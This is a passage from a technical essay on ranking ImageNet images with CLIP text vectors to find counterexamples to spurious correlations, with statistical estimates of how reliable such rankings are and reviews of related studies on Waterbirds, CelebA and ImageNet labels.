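Sorting the images of a single class by "in snow" can find images that break a spurious correlation. Most huskies are photographed outdoors in the snow, so a husky on a kitchen floor is an exception to the pattern a classifier could have learned. Sorting all of ImageNet would be much less useful, because the lowest-scoring images might show, for example, a teapot on a kitchen shelf. Other teapots aren't in snow either, so a classifier has had no chance to learn to associate teapots with snow.

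Comparing the average scores of classes takes little compute and finds classes where snow is common. A class's average also varies much less than the score of a single image. If the scores of individual huskies have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 1,300 of them has a standard error of only about 0.0006. Even a noisy score can therefore rank classes sensibly, so the sensible classes in the figures are weak evidence that the images within a class are ranked correctly.

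Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect a whole class. If CLIP gives every picture of a polar bear an inflated score for snow, including pictures taken in zoos, the class moves up the list regardless of how many of its pictures show snow. The same kind of error produces the high score for "tail" in pictures of cats whose tails are out of view. Classes in which snow is a core feature, such as ImageNet's class for alpine mountains, can also rank near the top, and someone has to remove them by hand.

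The average also doesn't show how much scores vary within a class. Suppose 650 pictures in one class show deep snow and score 0.30, while the other 650 show none and score 0.20. In another class, every picture shows a little snow and scores 0.25. Both classes average 0.25, but only the first has pictures without snow. Looking at 50 random images from each class would reveal this difference and give a rough estimate of the share of images without snow, which largely determines what the lowest-scoring images show.

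### How many of the lowest images lack snow

If 10% of the images in a class of 1,300 lack snow, the class has 130 counterexamples and 1,170 typical images. Suppose a researcher inspects the 50 images with the lowest scores. We can estimate how many of them lack snow if we assume that the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same variance. We measure scores in standard deviations and set the mean score to 0 for snow-free images and $d$ for snowy ones.

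The difference between a random snowy image's score and a random snow-free image's score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to $d=1.19$. The cut-off $t$ below which exactly 50 images fall satisfies

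$$130\,\Phi(t)+1170\,\Phi(t-d)=50$$

For $d=1.19$, the solution is $t\approx-0.85$. About 20% of the snow-free images, or 26 images, score below this cut-off. Only about 2% of the snowy images do, but there are 1,170 snowy images, so that adds another 24. Roughly half of the 50 lowest-scoring images therefore lack snow, and the rest are ordinary snowy pictures.

The table gives the results for other values. The last column shows how far up the ranking one must look to find 50 images without snow.

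| AUROC within the class | Lowest 50: images without snow | Highest 50: images with snow | Images to inspect to find 50 without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5 | 45 | 500 |
| 0.80 | 26 | 50 | 131 |
| 0.90 | 39 | 50 | 71 |
| 0.95 | 46 | 50 | 55 |

An AUROC of 0.8 makes the ranking useful for manual review but risky for automatic labeling. A person who checks the images starting from the lowest score finds 50 counterexamples after 131 images, instead of 500 without the ranking. If a program labels the lowest 50 as "without snow", about half of those labels are wrong, and a classifier's accuracy on those 50 images would partly measure how well it recognizes ordinary huskies in snow.

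Looking at fewer images raises the share that are correct. Under the same assumptions, with an AUROC of 0.8, about seven of the ten lowest-scoring images are correct, compared with half of the lowest-scoring 50.

Rarer counterexamples make the problem worse. If only 2% of the class's images lack snow, there are 26 such images. The 50 lowest-scoring images then include about 7 of them with an AUROC of 0.8 and about 17 with 0.95. Even with a perfect ranking, 24 of the 50 would show snow. Classes with the strongest spurious correlations have the fewest counterexamples, so they need the most accurate rankings.

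Small datasets have a similar limit. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, and if only five of them lack snow, at least half of the lowest ten must show snow. Wang and colleagues, who rank images by a classifier's activations instead of by text, note that their orderings are easier to see in the training set because it has about 25 times more images.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but it is least reliable in the tails, where the search takes place. The lowest 50 images are less than 4% of the class, so a ranking with a good AUROC can do worse among them than the table suggests, as in the earlier example of 20 snowy dogs at the very bottom.

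### Why the top of the ranking looks so good

According to the table, almost all of the 50 highest-scoring images are correct at an AUROC of 0.8, with about 0.2 mistakes expected. Even with random scores, 45 of the 50 would show snow, because 90% of the class does.

If 90% of a class's images show snow, a random ranking would still put five snow images at the top 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). A top row of five snow images is therefore weak evidence that the score works, and it reveals very little about the lowest-scoring images.

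A bottom row of five snow-free images is much better evidence. A random ranking would produce one about once in 100,000 times, a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 in about a quarter of classes, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 almost always. So one snow-free row rules out a random ranking, but not a ranking whose lowest 50 images are half wrong. Snow-free rows from three different classes would be stronger evidence against an AUROC of 0.8, since at that level all three would be snow-free only a little more than 1% of the time.

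By this reasoning, the "in snow" figure is stronger evidence than a typical illustration. If its bottom rows are as clean as the caption says, the vector separates images with snow from images without it better than chance in those classes. How much better is uncertain, because the calculation depends on the share of images without snow. Clean bottom rows are easier to get if 30% of a class lacks snow than if 10% does.

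The best human check of a similar ranking also left out the lowest-scoring images. Wang and colleagues took the top fifth of each ranking, 260 of 1,300 images, and asked workers whether heatmaps for a sample of them focused on the same visual feature. The workers confirmed this for 95.3% of 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature. For the bottom of the rankings, Wang and colleagues relied on pictures, though they picked the five classes in one figure at random, which makes it more representative than a figure of the most striking cases. People can say whether a picture contains a cue such as water, and their answers can be counted. The argument by Wang and colleagues that qualitative evidence is enough, because the presence of a cue is a qualitative notion, is therefore not convincing.

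Someone could count the images without snow fairly quickly by labeling the 50 lowest-scoring images and 50 random ones from each of 20 classes with high average scores, 2,000 images in all. The random sample would estimate the share of images without snow, and comparing it with the lowest-scoring sample would show how much the ranking helps find them.

### Other reasons for a low score

A picture from the husky class can score low for "in snow" even if it doesn't show a husky outside snow. For a single class, the simplest check is to look at the 50 lowest-scoring pictures, which takes a few minutes. Automatic checks become worthwhile with hundreds of classes and concepts.

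One cause of a low score is that the snow takes up little of the picture. *DetailCLIP* (2022) tested CLIP on sets of photographs with ever smaller objects, and CLIP got steadily worse at finding the right image from a text. Busy scenes can have the same effect. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects an image contains, the further its embedding lies from the text for any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the embeddings of the real images were about as close to the text as those of random noise.

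An object's position in the image also affects how well CLIP recognises it. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP models on photographs of a small object and a piece of furniture, where the correct answer named both. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 was 62.9% when the small object was near the centre and 31.9% when it was off to the side or underneath. For the larger ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 76.7%. The models also did worse away from the centre when objects of a fixed size were pasted onto textured backgrounds. In one example, Chew and colleagues broke down CLIP's image embedding into words, and "dog" was among the strongest when the dog was in the middle of the picture but disappeared when it was at the edge.

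These tests used objects, which usually cover a smaller area than snow does. But snow tends to lie around a dog rather than in the middle of the frame, so the same bias could lower the score of a close-up with a strip of snow along the edge.

Preprocessing may crop out some of the snow before the image reaches the model. CLIP's standard preprocessing shrinks the image until its shorter side fits, then cuts a square from the centre, so a photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 loses a third of its width. If the classifier under test crops its images in the same way, the picture works as a counterexample because the lost snow is missing from the classifier's input too. The picture doesn't work as a counterexample if the classifier receives the whole image, including the snow.

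The check for all of these cases is to score several overlapping crops, including the edges, and take the highest score. *DetailCLIP* uses a similar idea to find small objects. A husky picture that ranks low as a whole but has a crop with a high score probably contains snow. However, a white wall or a bedsheet is more likely to be mistaken for snow when it fills a crop, so this method will also discard some true counterexamples.

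Chew and colleagues drew red boxes around objects to increase the objects' influence on CLIP's output. This raised accuracy on off-centre objects by 40 percentage points for one model, but lowered it by 10 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and made no difference for ViT-L/14. Drawing red boxes is therefore not a dependable check for the original CLIP models.

Drawings, toys and other unusual styles are another cause of low scores. A cartoon husky in a snowfield may score low because it looks unlike the photographs of snow that CLIP has seen. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation set from scratch. The annotators marked 410 of the 31,448 single-label images as renditions, meaning drawings, toys and the like. At the same rate, a class of 1,300 images would have about 17 renditions, which could fill a third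 of the lowest 50 places if all of them scored low.

To help with this check, a researcher can also build text vectors for "a drawing" and "a toy" and set aside the images that score high on either. This step may matter more for features from ordinary classifiers than for CLIP's own. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models, and all were less accurate on renditions. The largest drops, of 7 to 10 percentage points, were in models trained without text.

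Wrong labels are a more serious problem. A photograph of a sofa labeled "husky" may lack snow, but it doesn't break the correlation between huskies and snow because it contains no husky. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the validation labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained nothing from any ImageNet class.

Sorting by snow concentrates label errors at the bottom. Suppose 65 of the 1,300 images in the husky class don't show a husky, and 90% of these, about 59, lack snow. Of the 1,235 real huskies, 10% lack snow, or about 124. Nearly a third of the snow-free images are then mislabelled, compared with 5% of the whole class. This would happen even with a perfect snow ranking. The true share may be lower, because many mislabelled images show lookalikes, and a malamute labelled as a husky is about as likely to stand in snow as a husky is.

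*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured a similar effect when selecting only the ImageNet validation images that classifiers got wrong, using the new labels from Volkov and colleagues as the truth. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the whole set, but for 61% of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were the kind such a selection is meant to find, with one correctly labelled object that every model missed. These percentages don't apply to concept scores, which select images by content rather than failure. The same caution still applies, because both methods keep the extreme end of a distribution, where unusual images of every kind collect. Guo recommends correcting the labels of such images before treating the rest as hard.

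Errors are sometimes more common among a class's highest-scoring images than among its lowest. Wang and colleagues looked at classes where a cue made classifiers less accurate, such as "car wheel", where the cue is the body of the car. In the five most extreme of these classes, 80% of the images in the top tenth of the ranking contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. This happens when the cue is an object with its own class, so the image could reasonably carry either label. The top of a car-wheel ranking therefore needs more checking than the bottom.

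Labels of validation images can be checked against the new annotations. Volkov and colleagues didn't annotate the training set, which holds most of the images, so a person or a model has to check those. Guo used two recent vision–language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only when both rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong, and they caught 68% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, they caught only 7% of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. Two models can therefore reduce the work, but a set may still contain wrong labels even if they flag none.

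The last cause is noise from the part that all text embeddings share, which can lower an image's score regardless of how much snow it shows. One can check for this by ranking the class again after subtracting the neutral vector and keeping only the images that are at the bottom both times.

### Concept logic

Ranking handles one concept at a time and relies on class labels. The search for skis without snow or people, mentioned earlier as a way around negation, needs no labels and combines several concepts. Moayeri and colleagues call the method concept logic. A query is a list of conditions, each made up of a concept $c$, a number $k$ and a sign $s$. An image $x$ meets the condition if

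$$s\cdot\frac{\cos(v_c,x)-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ k$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for $c$ over the whole collection. With $s=+1$, the image has to score at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean. With $s=-1$, it has to score at least $k$ below. The search returns the images that meet every condition.

Standard deviations are necessary because raw similarities are hard to compare between concepts. A score of 0.25 might be high for "skis" but ordinary for "indoors". The number of standard deviations from the mean measures how unusual a score is for its concept.

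Moayeri and colleagues give three example searches:

| Search | Conditions, in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|
| A dog on the beach at sunset | "a dog" at least 2.25 above, "the beach" at least 2 above, "the sunset" at least 2 above |
| Skis without snow or people | "skis" at least 4 above, "snow" at least 2 below, "human" at least 1 below |
| An orange cat that is not indoors | "cat" at least 3 above, "orange" at least 2 above, "indoors" below the mean |

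The search for skis is meant to find counterexamples, since skis usually appear in snow and on people's feet. Here too, Moayeri and colleagues show only the images that each query returned. They don't report how many met the description or how many suitable images the search missed. It is also unclear which encoder someone repeating the skis search would need, because the main figure appears to name a DINO vision transformer while the appendix lists a DINO ResNet.

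The conditions are very strict. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, about 41 images in a collection of 1.28 million, the size of ImageNet's training set, would pass the limit for skis. About one of those would also pass the limit for snow, and that image would probably fail the limit for people. The search still returned images, presumably because pictures of skis form a separate group with much higher scores than a normal distribution would predict.

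The limit for snow probably excludes many good images. Most pictures in a general collection contain no snow, so a picture with the mean score is already fairly free of it. A photo of skis leaning against a garage wall might get an average score for snow and fail the condition. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 2% of images would pass. Lowering $k$ returns more images, including more wrong ones, and Moayeri and colleagues give no rule for choosing it. For a labelled class, it would make more sense to compute the mean and standard deviation within the class, because the aim is to find pictures with less snow than other pictures of skis.

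When a class has several spurious cues, Wang and colleagues standardise the scores within the class, but they average them instead of setting a limit for each cue. Suppose one picture scores 1 standard deviation below the class mean for both snow and people, and another scores 3 below for people but 1 above for snow. Both average −1, so they rank equally, although the second picture probably shows plenty of snow. Concept logic that required a score at least 1 standard deviation below the mean for each cue would accept only the first.

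However, ranking images by their average score always gives the researcher 50 lowest-scoring images to inspect, while requiring images to meet every condition on a list may return none. Errors also accumulate with each condition. If 80% of the returned images actually lack snow, 80% lack people and the errors are independent, only 64% lack both.

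## Whether models fail on the images found

A low score for "in snow" is evidence only that an image lacks snow. A classifier might still recognise all of the 50 lowest-scoring huskies, even if they do stand on grass, sand and carpet. To conclude that a classifier fails because it relies on snow, a researcher has to show that these images lack snow, that snow is correlated with huskies in the dataset, and that this particular classifier uses snow.

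Checking the correlation requires images from other classes, because snow helps a classifier recognize huskies only if it is rarer in the classes that the classifier could confuse with them. If 90% of huskies and 5% of other dogs stand in snow, snow multiplies the odds of a husky by 18. If 90% of malamutes stand in snow too, snow doesn't help tell a husky from a malamute, though it still makes a beagle unlikely. Labelling a few hundred random images from each class is enough to estimate these shares.

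Different models may rely on different cues, so testing whether a model relies on one requires running that model. The simplest test compares the model's accuracy on images of the class with and without the cue. A stricter test changes only the cue within an image, because two sets of photographs usually differ in other ways too. Moayeri and colleagues ran neither test, but some of the same researchers compared accuracies on a large scale in *Spuriosity Rankings*, where they ranked images using a network's neurons.

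### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on images altered to fool it. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each ImageNet class, the team took the five neurons in the penultimate layer that contributed most to the class score, measuring each neuron's contribution as its average activation times its weight.

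Five paid workers then judged each neuron using the five images of the class that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions that activated it, and copies of the images altered to exaggerate the pattern. If most workers thought the neuron focused on the background or on a separate object, it counted as spurious for that class. Including the 232 classes that Singla and Feizi had covered earlier, this produced 5,000 annotated class-neuron pairs. Of these, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes.

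Some of the votes were close. For the Alpine ibex, three workers thought a neuron focused on the mountains or the background, and two thought it focused on the animal. The other 643 classes may also have spurious cues, since five neurons of one network can't cover every cue models might use.

Wang and colleagues call the strength of the spurious cues in an image its spuriosity. For an image $x$ of class $c$, they compute it as

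$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of neurons that are spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the images of the class. A text-based version would replace $r_i(x)$ with the image's cosine similarity to a concept vector.

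A model's spurious gap on a class is its accuracy on the class's ten highest-ranked validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. Wang and colleagues measured it for 89 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised models and versions of CLIP. Every model did worse on the lowest-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points when averaged over the 357 classes. Each average covers 3,570 images at each end of the rankings, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

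The gap of a single class is much less certain, because one image changes it by ten points. Even so, the variance of the gaps was 3.1 times larger between classes than between models. Models also tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.69 between two models' gaps across classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend more on its training data than on how it was trained.

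The conclusion is plausible, but the correlation has a simpler partial explanation. All 89 models were tested on the same 20 images per class. If three of the ten lowest-ranked images are blurred or mislabeled, every model loses accuracy on them, and the gaps of any two models rise together. Measuring the two models' gaps on separate halves of the images would remove this effect.

A second experiment by the same researchers avoids part of the problem. They greyed out, blurred or scrambled the region that a neuron responded to, and measured how much accuracy changed. The changes for a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer had a correlation of 0.72. Each image is compared with an altered copy of itself, so a wrong label mostly lowers accuracy both before and after the change. However, the correlation covers core features as well as spurious ones, and two models would both lose accuracy when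 a lizard's body was altered, even if they used different backgrounds.

### Classes where the cue makes models worse

The gap was negative in 15.7% of the 357 classes (about 56), so models did better on these when the cue was weak. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy averaged 54.2 points lower on the images that showed the most car.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call spurious feature collision, in which a spurious feature of one class is a core feature of another. For example, the body of a car is a core feature of ImageNet's many car classes, so a model given a picture of a whole car labelled "car wheel" tends to predict a type of car. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were also core for a different class. This overlap lowers accuracy only when the feature points more strongly to the other class than to the labelled one.

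Many of these errors are arguably due to the labels, since the images could carry either label. ReaL, a second set of labels for ImageNet, marks 14% of validation images as showing objects from several classes. Among the highest-ranked images in classes with a gap below −20 points, the share was 42%.

Some of the mildly negative gaps are probably due to chance. If the true gap were 20 points in every class, and the average accuracy of the 89 models on a single image had a standard deviation of 30 points, the measured gap of a class would have a standard error of about 13 points. About 7% of classes would then show a negative gap by chance. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the 15.7%, but not a gap of −54 points.

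So the images that score lowest in a search with text vectors aren't always the hard ones. If images of car wheels are sorted by "on a car", the bottom of the ranking contains loose wheels, which models recognise best. These images are counterexamples in that they lack the usual cue, but a test set made of them would make a classifier look better than it is.

### The same test with text vectors

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues propose a version of their method that needs no annotated neurons. A researcher writes down possible spurious cues, uses a model such as CLIP to sort the images of a class by their similarity to each phrase, and measures the accuracy of the model under test on the most and least similar images. If accuracy does not differ between the two groups, the researcher drops the cue, because the model is apparently not biased towards it. Wang and colleagues report no experiment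 with this version.

A poor ranking can hide a real bias. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of huskies in snow and 60% of those without snow, a true gap of 30 points. In the earlier example, a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 put 26 snow-free images among the lowest 50 and almost none among the highest 50. The measured gap would be about 30 × 26/50, or 16 points. If the vector ranks no better than chance, as seems to be the case for visible tails, the measured gap disappears and the researcher dismisses a cue that the classifier does use. Labelling the images at both ends of the ranking shows how far the measured gap understates the true one.

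Testing many phrases creates the opposite problem, because some will appear to reveal a bias by chance. If a classifier is right 80% of the time regardless of the cue, and the test uses ten images at each end, the gap in accuracy between the ends reaches 20 points by chance about one time in five. A list of 200 irrelevant phrases would then produce about 40 apparent biases. With 100 images at each end, it would produce almost none. ImageNet's validation set is too small for that, so a researcher would have to use training images, which the classifier may have memorised. One solution is to train the classifier on four fifths of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat until every image has been left out once.

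Later studies have run parts of the procedure. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested written hypotheses about a model's failures. For each description, the researchers looked through the 80 images that CLIP scored as most similar to it and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on other images of the class. The manual check is a sensible addition because it establishes whether the images match the description before anyone looks at the accuracy.

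Kim, Mo and colleagues, who developed the Bias-to-Text method, measured how an image's similarity to a keyword relates to a classifier's errors within a class. An AUROC below 0.5 means the classifier failed more often on images that matched the keyword better. For landbirds, the AUROC was 0.28 for "beach" and 0.32 for "water". For people with blond hair, it was 0.38 for "man" and 0.56 for "face", which is close to chance.

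These results show that scores from text can predict where a classifier fails. But the conditions were favourable, since both datasets have a strong built-in correlation and the keywords came from captions of misclassified images. The failures are also at the top of the ranking for "beach" rather than at the bottom of a ranking for "forest".

On ImageNet, small subgroups are a bigger obstacle. *Clarify* (2024), which has people describe a classifier's mistakes in words, tested the automatic part of Bias-to-Text on several ImageNet classes. One high-scoring keyword was "street lamp". Accuracy in the matching subgroup was zero, but that subgroup contained only one image.

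### Waterbirds and CelebA

Datasets with labels for the spurious cue make it possible to test each claim separately. In Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the pasted background usually matches the kind of bird. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, list the size of each group in the training data and the accuracy of two CLIP models that had never trained on Waterbirds:

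| Group | Training images | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 91.6% | 55.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 59.0% | 34.0% |

Bird type and background are correlated in the dataset, where 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds are on water. Both CLIP models use the background to classify the birds, as shown by their lower accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They must have learned to do this from their own training data.

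Low accuracy on counterexamples isn't enough to prove that a model relies on the background. The larger model recognises only 34.0% of waterbirds on land, but it also recognises only 55.6% of them on water, so it tends to answer "landbird" whatever the background. Changing the background accounts for about 22 points of the error on land, and the other 44 points would remain even with water behind every bird.

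In CelebA, gender is the spurious cue for blond hair. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) reports that 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women, so blond men are the counterexamples. Image classifiers trained on CelebA often do badly on blond men, but when Yang, Nushi and colleagues tested CLIP, its accuracy did not drop for this group. CLIP therefore doesn't appear to rely on the correlation, even though it is strong in the dataset. Looking at the lowest-scoring images could not have revealed this.

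Wang and colleagues also tried their neurons on both datasets. In Waterbirds, the lowest-ranked images in each class had the opposite background, as intended. In CelebA, the highest-ranked images for some neurons seemed to show people of one race and the lowest-ranked images people of another. Wang and colleagues suggest that classifiers may fail on blond people with brown skin. This is a reasonable hypothesis about a bias that others had missed, but their evidence is rows of pictures, and they didn't measure accuracy for that group.

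As described earlier, Kim, Mo and colleagues used CLIP's text scores to recover the minority groups in both datasets almost perfectly. Their appendix lists the words they used for land ("forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch") and for water ("ocean", "beach", "surfer", "boat", "dock", "water" and "lake"). For CelebA, they used "man" and "male" on one side and no group name on the other.

Bias-to-Text outperformed three methods, two of which also use CLIP's embeddings. Domino sorts the images into clusters, and Failure Direction trains a linear classifier to separate correctly classified images from errors. The embeddings evidently contain the background, so the advantage of Bias-to-Text comes from naming it in the prompts. This makes the comparison somewhat unequal, because the other methods have to discover the background cue from a model's mistakes.

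The third method, Just Train Twice (JTT), treats the images a classifier gets wrong as the minority group. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) compared the groups that JTT finds in CelebA with the dataset's labels and found that the groups mostly matched hair colour, not gender. A list of misclassified images is therefore a poor substitute for a list of images without the cue.

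### Whether spurious cues mislead CLIP itself

The smaller CLIP model in the table loses 49 points on landbirds when the background changes to water. Kim, Mo and colleagues found that CLIP models of the same ResNet-50 type separated the two backgrounds almost perfectly. The background strongly affects CLIP's image embedding, which makes CLIP poor at classifying birds but good at classifying backgrounds. The same effect helps when ranking huskies by "in snow".

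The ranking is less accurate if the dog also raises the score for snow. An association between dogs and snow in CLIP's training data could cause both errors, and there is good evidence that CLIP learned such associations for many classes. Yang, Nushi and colleagues used an object detector to find things that appear beside the labelled object in ImageNet, and compared CLIP's accuracy with and without them. Accuracy on can openers fell by 45.2 points when there was no can in the picture, and accuracy on pencil sharpeners fell by 8.4 points when there was no pencil. The largest drop was for baby pacifiers without a baby, at 62.1 points in one of the paper's tables and about 69 in its text. CLIP often mistook these pacifiers for water bottles.

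CLIP still seems less vulnerable to spurious correlations than classifiers trained on a labelled dataset. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, CLIP models used with text prompts did better on the lowest-ranked images than their accuracy on the highest-ranked images predicted. Much of this advantage disappeared when the same image encoder was used with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared the two approaches directly. They looked for images that CLIP scored highly for a class they didn't belong to. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the embeddings of these images into components, and flagged any component that contributed far more to the class score than it did in real images of the class. They inspected the flagged components and identified 57 cases of spurious correlations, then added 50 that earlier work had found in ImageNet.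 Then they computed the AUROC for separating real images of a class from the misleading ones.

Text scores separated the images better than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings did, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. The linear classifiers did better than text on ambiguous words, such as "crane", and on pictures with writing in them. The choice of cases may explain part of text's advantage on spurious cues, since the 50 cases from earlier work are artefacts of ImageNet, on which the linear classifiers were trained. The other 57 came from CLIP's own mistakes with text, which should have put text at a disadvantage.

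Better prompts did not measurably help with spurious cues. Templates changed the AUROC by −0.002 and longer class descriptions by −0.001, both well within the standard error of 0.011. For ambiguous words, longer descriptions raised the AUROC by 0.135. Averaging a concept vector over many sentences should therefore help with wording, but probably not with associations CLIP learned from its training images.

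*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports that on Waterbirds, patches showing the background matched a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird" better than patches showing the bird did. This did not happen on CelebA, where the cue is in the face itself. The Waterbirds result is only indirect evidence of how strongly CLIP associates birds with their backgrounds, because CLIP's training matches text to the embedding of the whole image, and similarities for single patches can be misleading.

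All of these tests used class names. If the phrase "in snow" has the corresponding flaw, small, blurred or half-hidden huskies would rank at the bottom, as could also happen with a faulty aligner. A classifier would fail on these images because the dog is too hard to make out, and the resulting accuracy gap would look the same as one caused by relying on snow.

A researcher can check for this without labels by also scoring each image for "a photo of a husky" and computing the correlation between the two scores within the class. A correlation near zero is reassuring, but a high one is harder to interpret because the snow itself may have raised the husky score. In that case, it is better to compare the dog's size and sharpness across images than to compare CLIP's husky scores.

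### Separating the missing cue from other difficulties

Even with a perfect snow ranking, a classifier may fail on the lowest-ranked husky images for reasons other than the missing snow. Wrong labels alone could produce a large gap. In the earlier example, 5% of the husky class showed no husky, and these images made up nearly a third of the snow-free ones. Suppose a classifier predicts "husky" for 85% of real huskies, with or without snow, and for 5% of the mislabelled images. Its accuracy would be about 85% on the snowy images and 59% on the others. This gap of roughly 25 points is as large as those in *Spuriosity Rankings*, even though the classifier does not use snow.

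The first precaution is therefore to remove the wrong labels. The second is to compare the images without snow with a fair group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* used the 100 images most similar to "a photo of [class]" as its comparison group, and for most classes the model did much better on these than on the class as a whole. They are presumably the clearest pictures, so the model would appear weak on almost any other subset by comparison.

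Random images from the class are a better baseline, but they don't rule out differences in framing or pose. Matching controls for these differences more directly. For each image of a husky without snow, the researcher picks one with snow that has similar sharpness, a husky of similar size and pose, and a similar number of other objects. Assembling fifty pairs by hand takes perhaps an hour.

An easier control uses unrelated phrases. The researcher sorts the same husky images by 20 concepts that should have nothing to do with the class, such as "polka-dotted", and measures the accuracy gap for each. Some gaps will appear because unusual images collect at the ends of many rankings. If the gap for "in snow" is no larger than these, it gives no reason to think that snow causes the errors. Researchers test concept activation vectors in the same way, by comparing them with vectors trained on random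 images.

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret such gaps. CounterAnimals is a collection of animal photographs with an "easy" part and a "hard" part. Its makers attributed CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard part to unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested this explanation by masking one group of similar image patches at a time to measure how much each group contributed to CLIP's answer, then checking whether the important patches lay on the animal or in the background.

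CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. But the share of errors that came from the background was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Differences in pose and viewpoint seem to explain much of the lower accuracy.

This is a strong objection to reading every accuracy gap as background bias, but the method can miss the kind of failure that matters for counterexamples. It counts an error as background-driven when the background supported the wrong answer. Suppose a model calls a husky on a lawn a malamute, but would have answered correctly if there had been snow. The wrong answer rests on the dog's face and fur, so the method attributes the error to the animal rather than to the missing snow.

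Agarwal and colleagues tested this directly by using an image-editing model to put the objects from 50 images of each of 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different settings, which gave 33,000 pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on these pictures was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others, in line with the large differences between classes in *Spuriosity Rankings*. Part of the drop may come from the editing itself, since the originals were not edited.

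Changing a cue directly can show clearly whether a model uses it. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images and suspected that it used a red tint as a sign that a spot was harmless. When they made the test images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on harmless spots rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A general loss of image quality would not have raised accuracy on harmless spots, so the classifier must have been using the colour.

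Convincing explanations often fail such tests. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected errors that GPT-4o made when answering questions about pictures, and kept 194 that both GPT-4o and human reviewers blamed on a spurious cue. In one, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining on a sunny day. For each error, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. Accuracy on the two groups differed by at least 30 points in at least one of three models for only 124 of the 194 errors. More than a third of the cues that reviewers had blamed therefore had no large effect in any of the three models, and a few of the large differences may be due to chance because each group had only ten images.

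The same design would work for huskies. A researcher could take 50 photographs of huskies in snow and use an editing model to make two copies of each, one with the snow replaced by grass and one with it replaced by different snow. Both copies would contain the same dog and the same traces of editing. If the classifier recognises the dog in the new snow but not on the grass, it relies on the snow.

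## Choosing which concepts to test

A text vector can measure only a concept that someone has thought to name. Suppose huskies in snow usually wear a harness and a classifier relies on the harness. Ranking the husky images by "in snow" will find some of the classifier's failures but wrongly suggest that snow causes them. To discover the mistake, someone would also have to test "wearing a harness".

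For a single class, the simplest way to find candidate concepts is to look at a random sample of its photographs, since a cue that appears in 80% of the class will be in about 40 of 50 pictures. Automatic methods are more useful for many classes, for specialised images such as X-rays, and for cues that people overlook. The table compares four of these methods.

| Source of candidates | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
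|---|---|---|---|
| Lists ranked by sensitivity | Phrases and the classifier | Phrases ordered by their effect on a class score | Anything not on the list |
| Captions of misclassified images | Labelled images and the classifier's answers | Words that recur in the captions of errors | Cues that no image in the data contradicts, and things captions leave out |
| Weights of a fine-tuned classifier | Training images with labels and captions | Phrases close to the weights of one class | Things captions leave out |
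| Decomposed embeddings | Image embeddings | Groups of similar images, which get names afterwards | Things the embeddings don't contain, and whether a classifier uses the cue |

### Lists ranked by sensitivity

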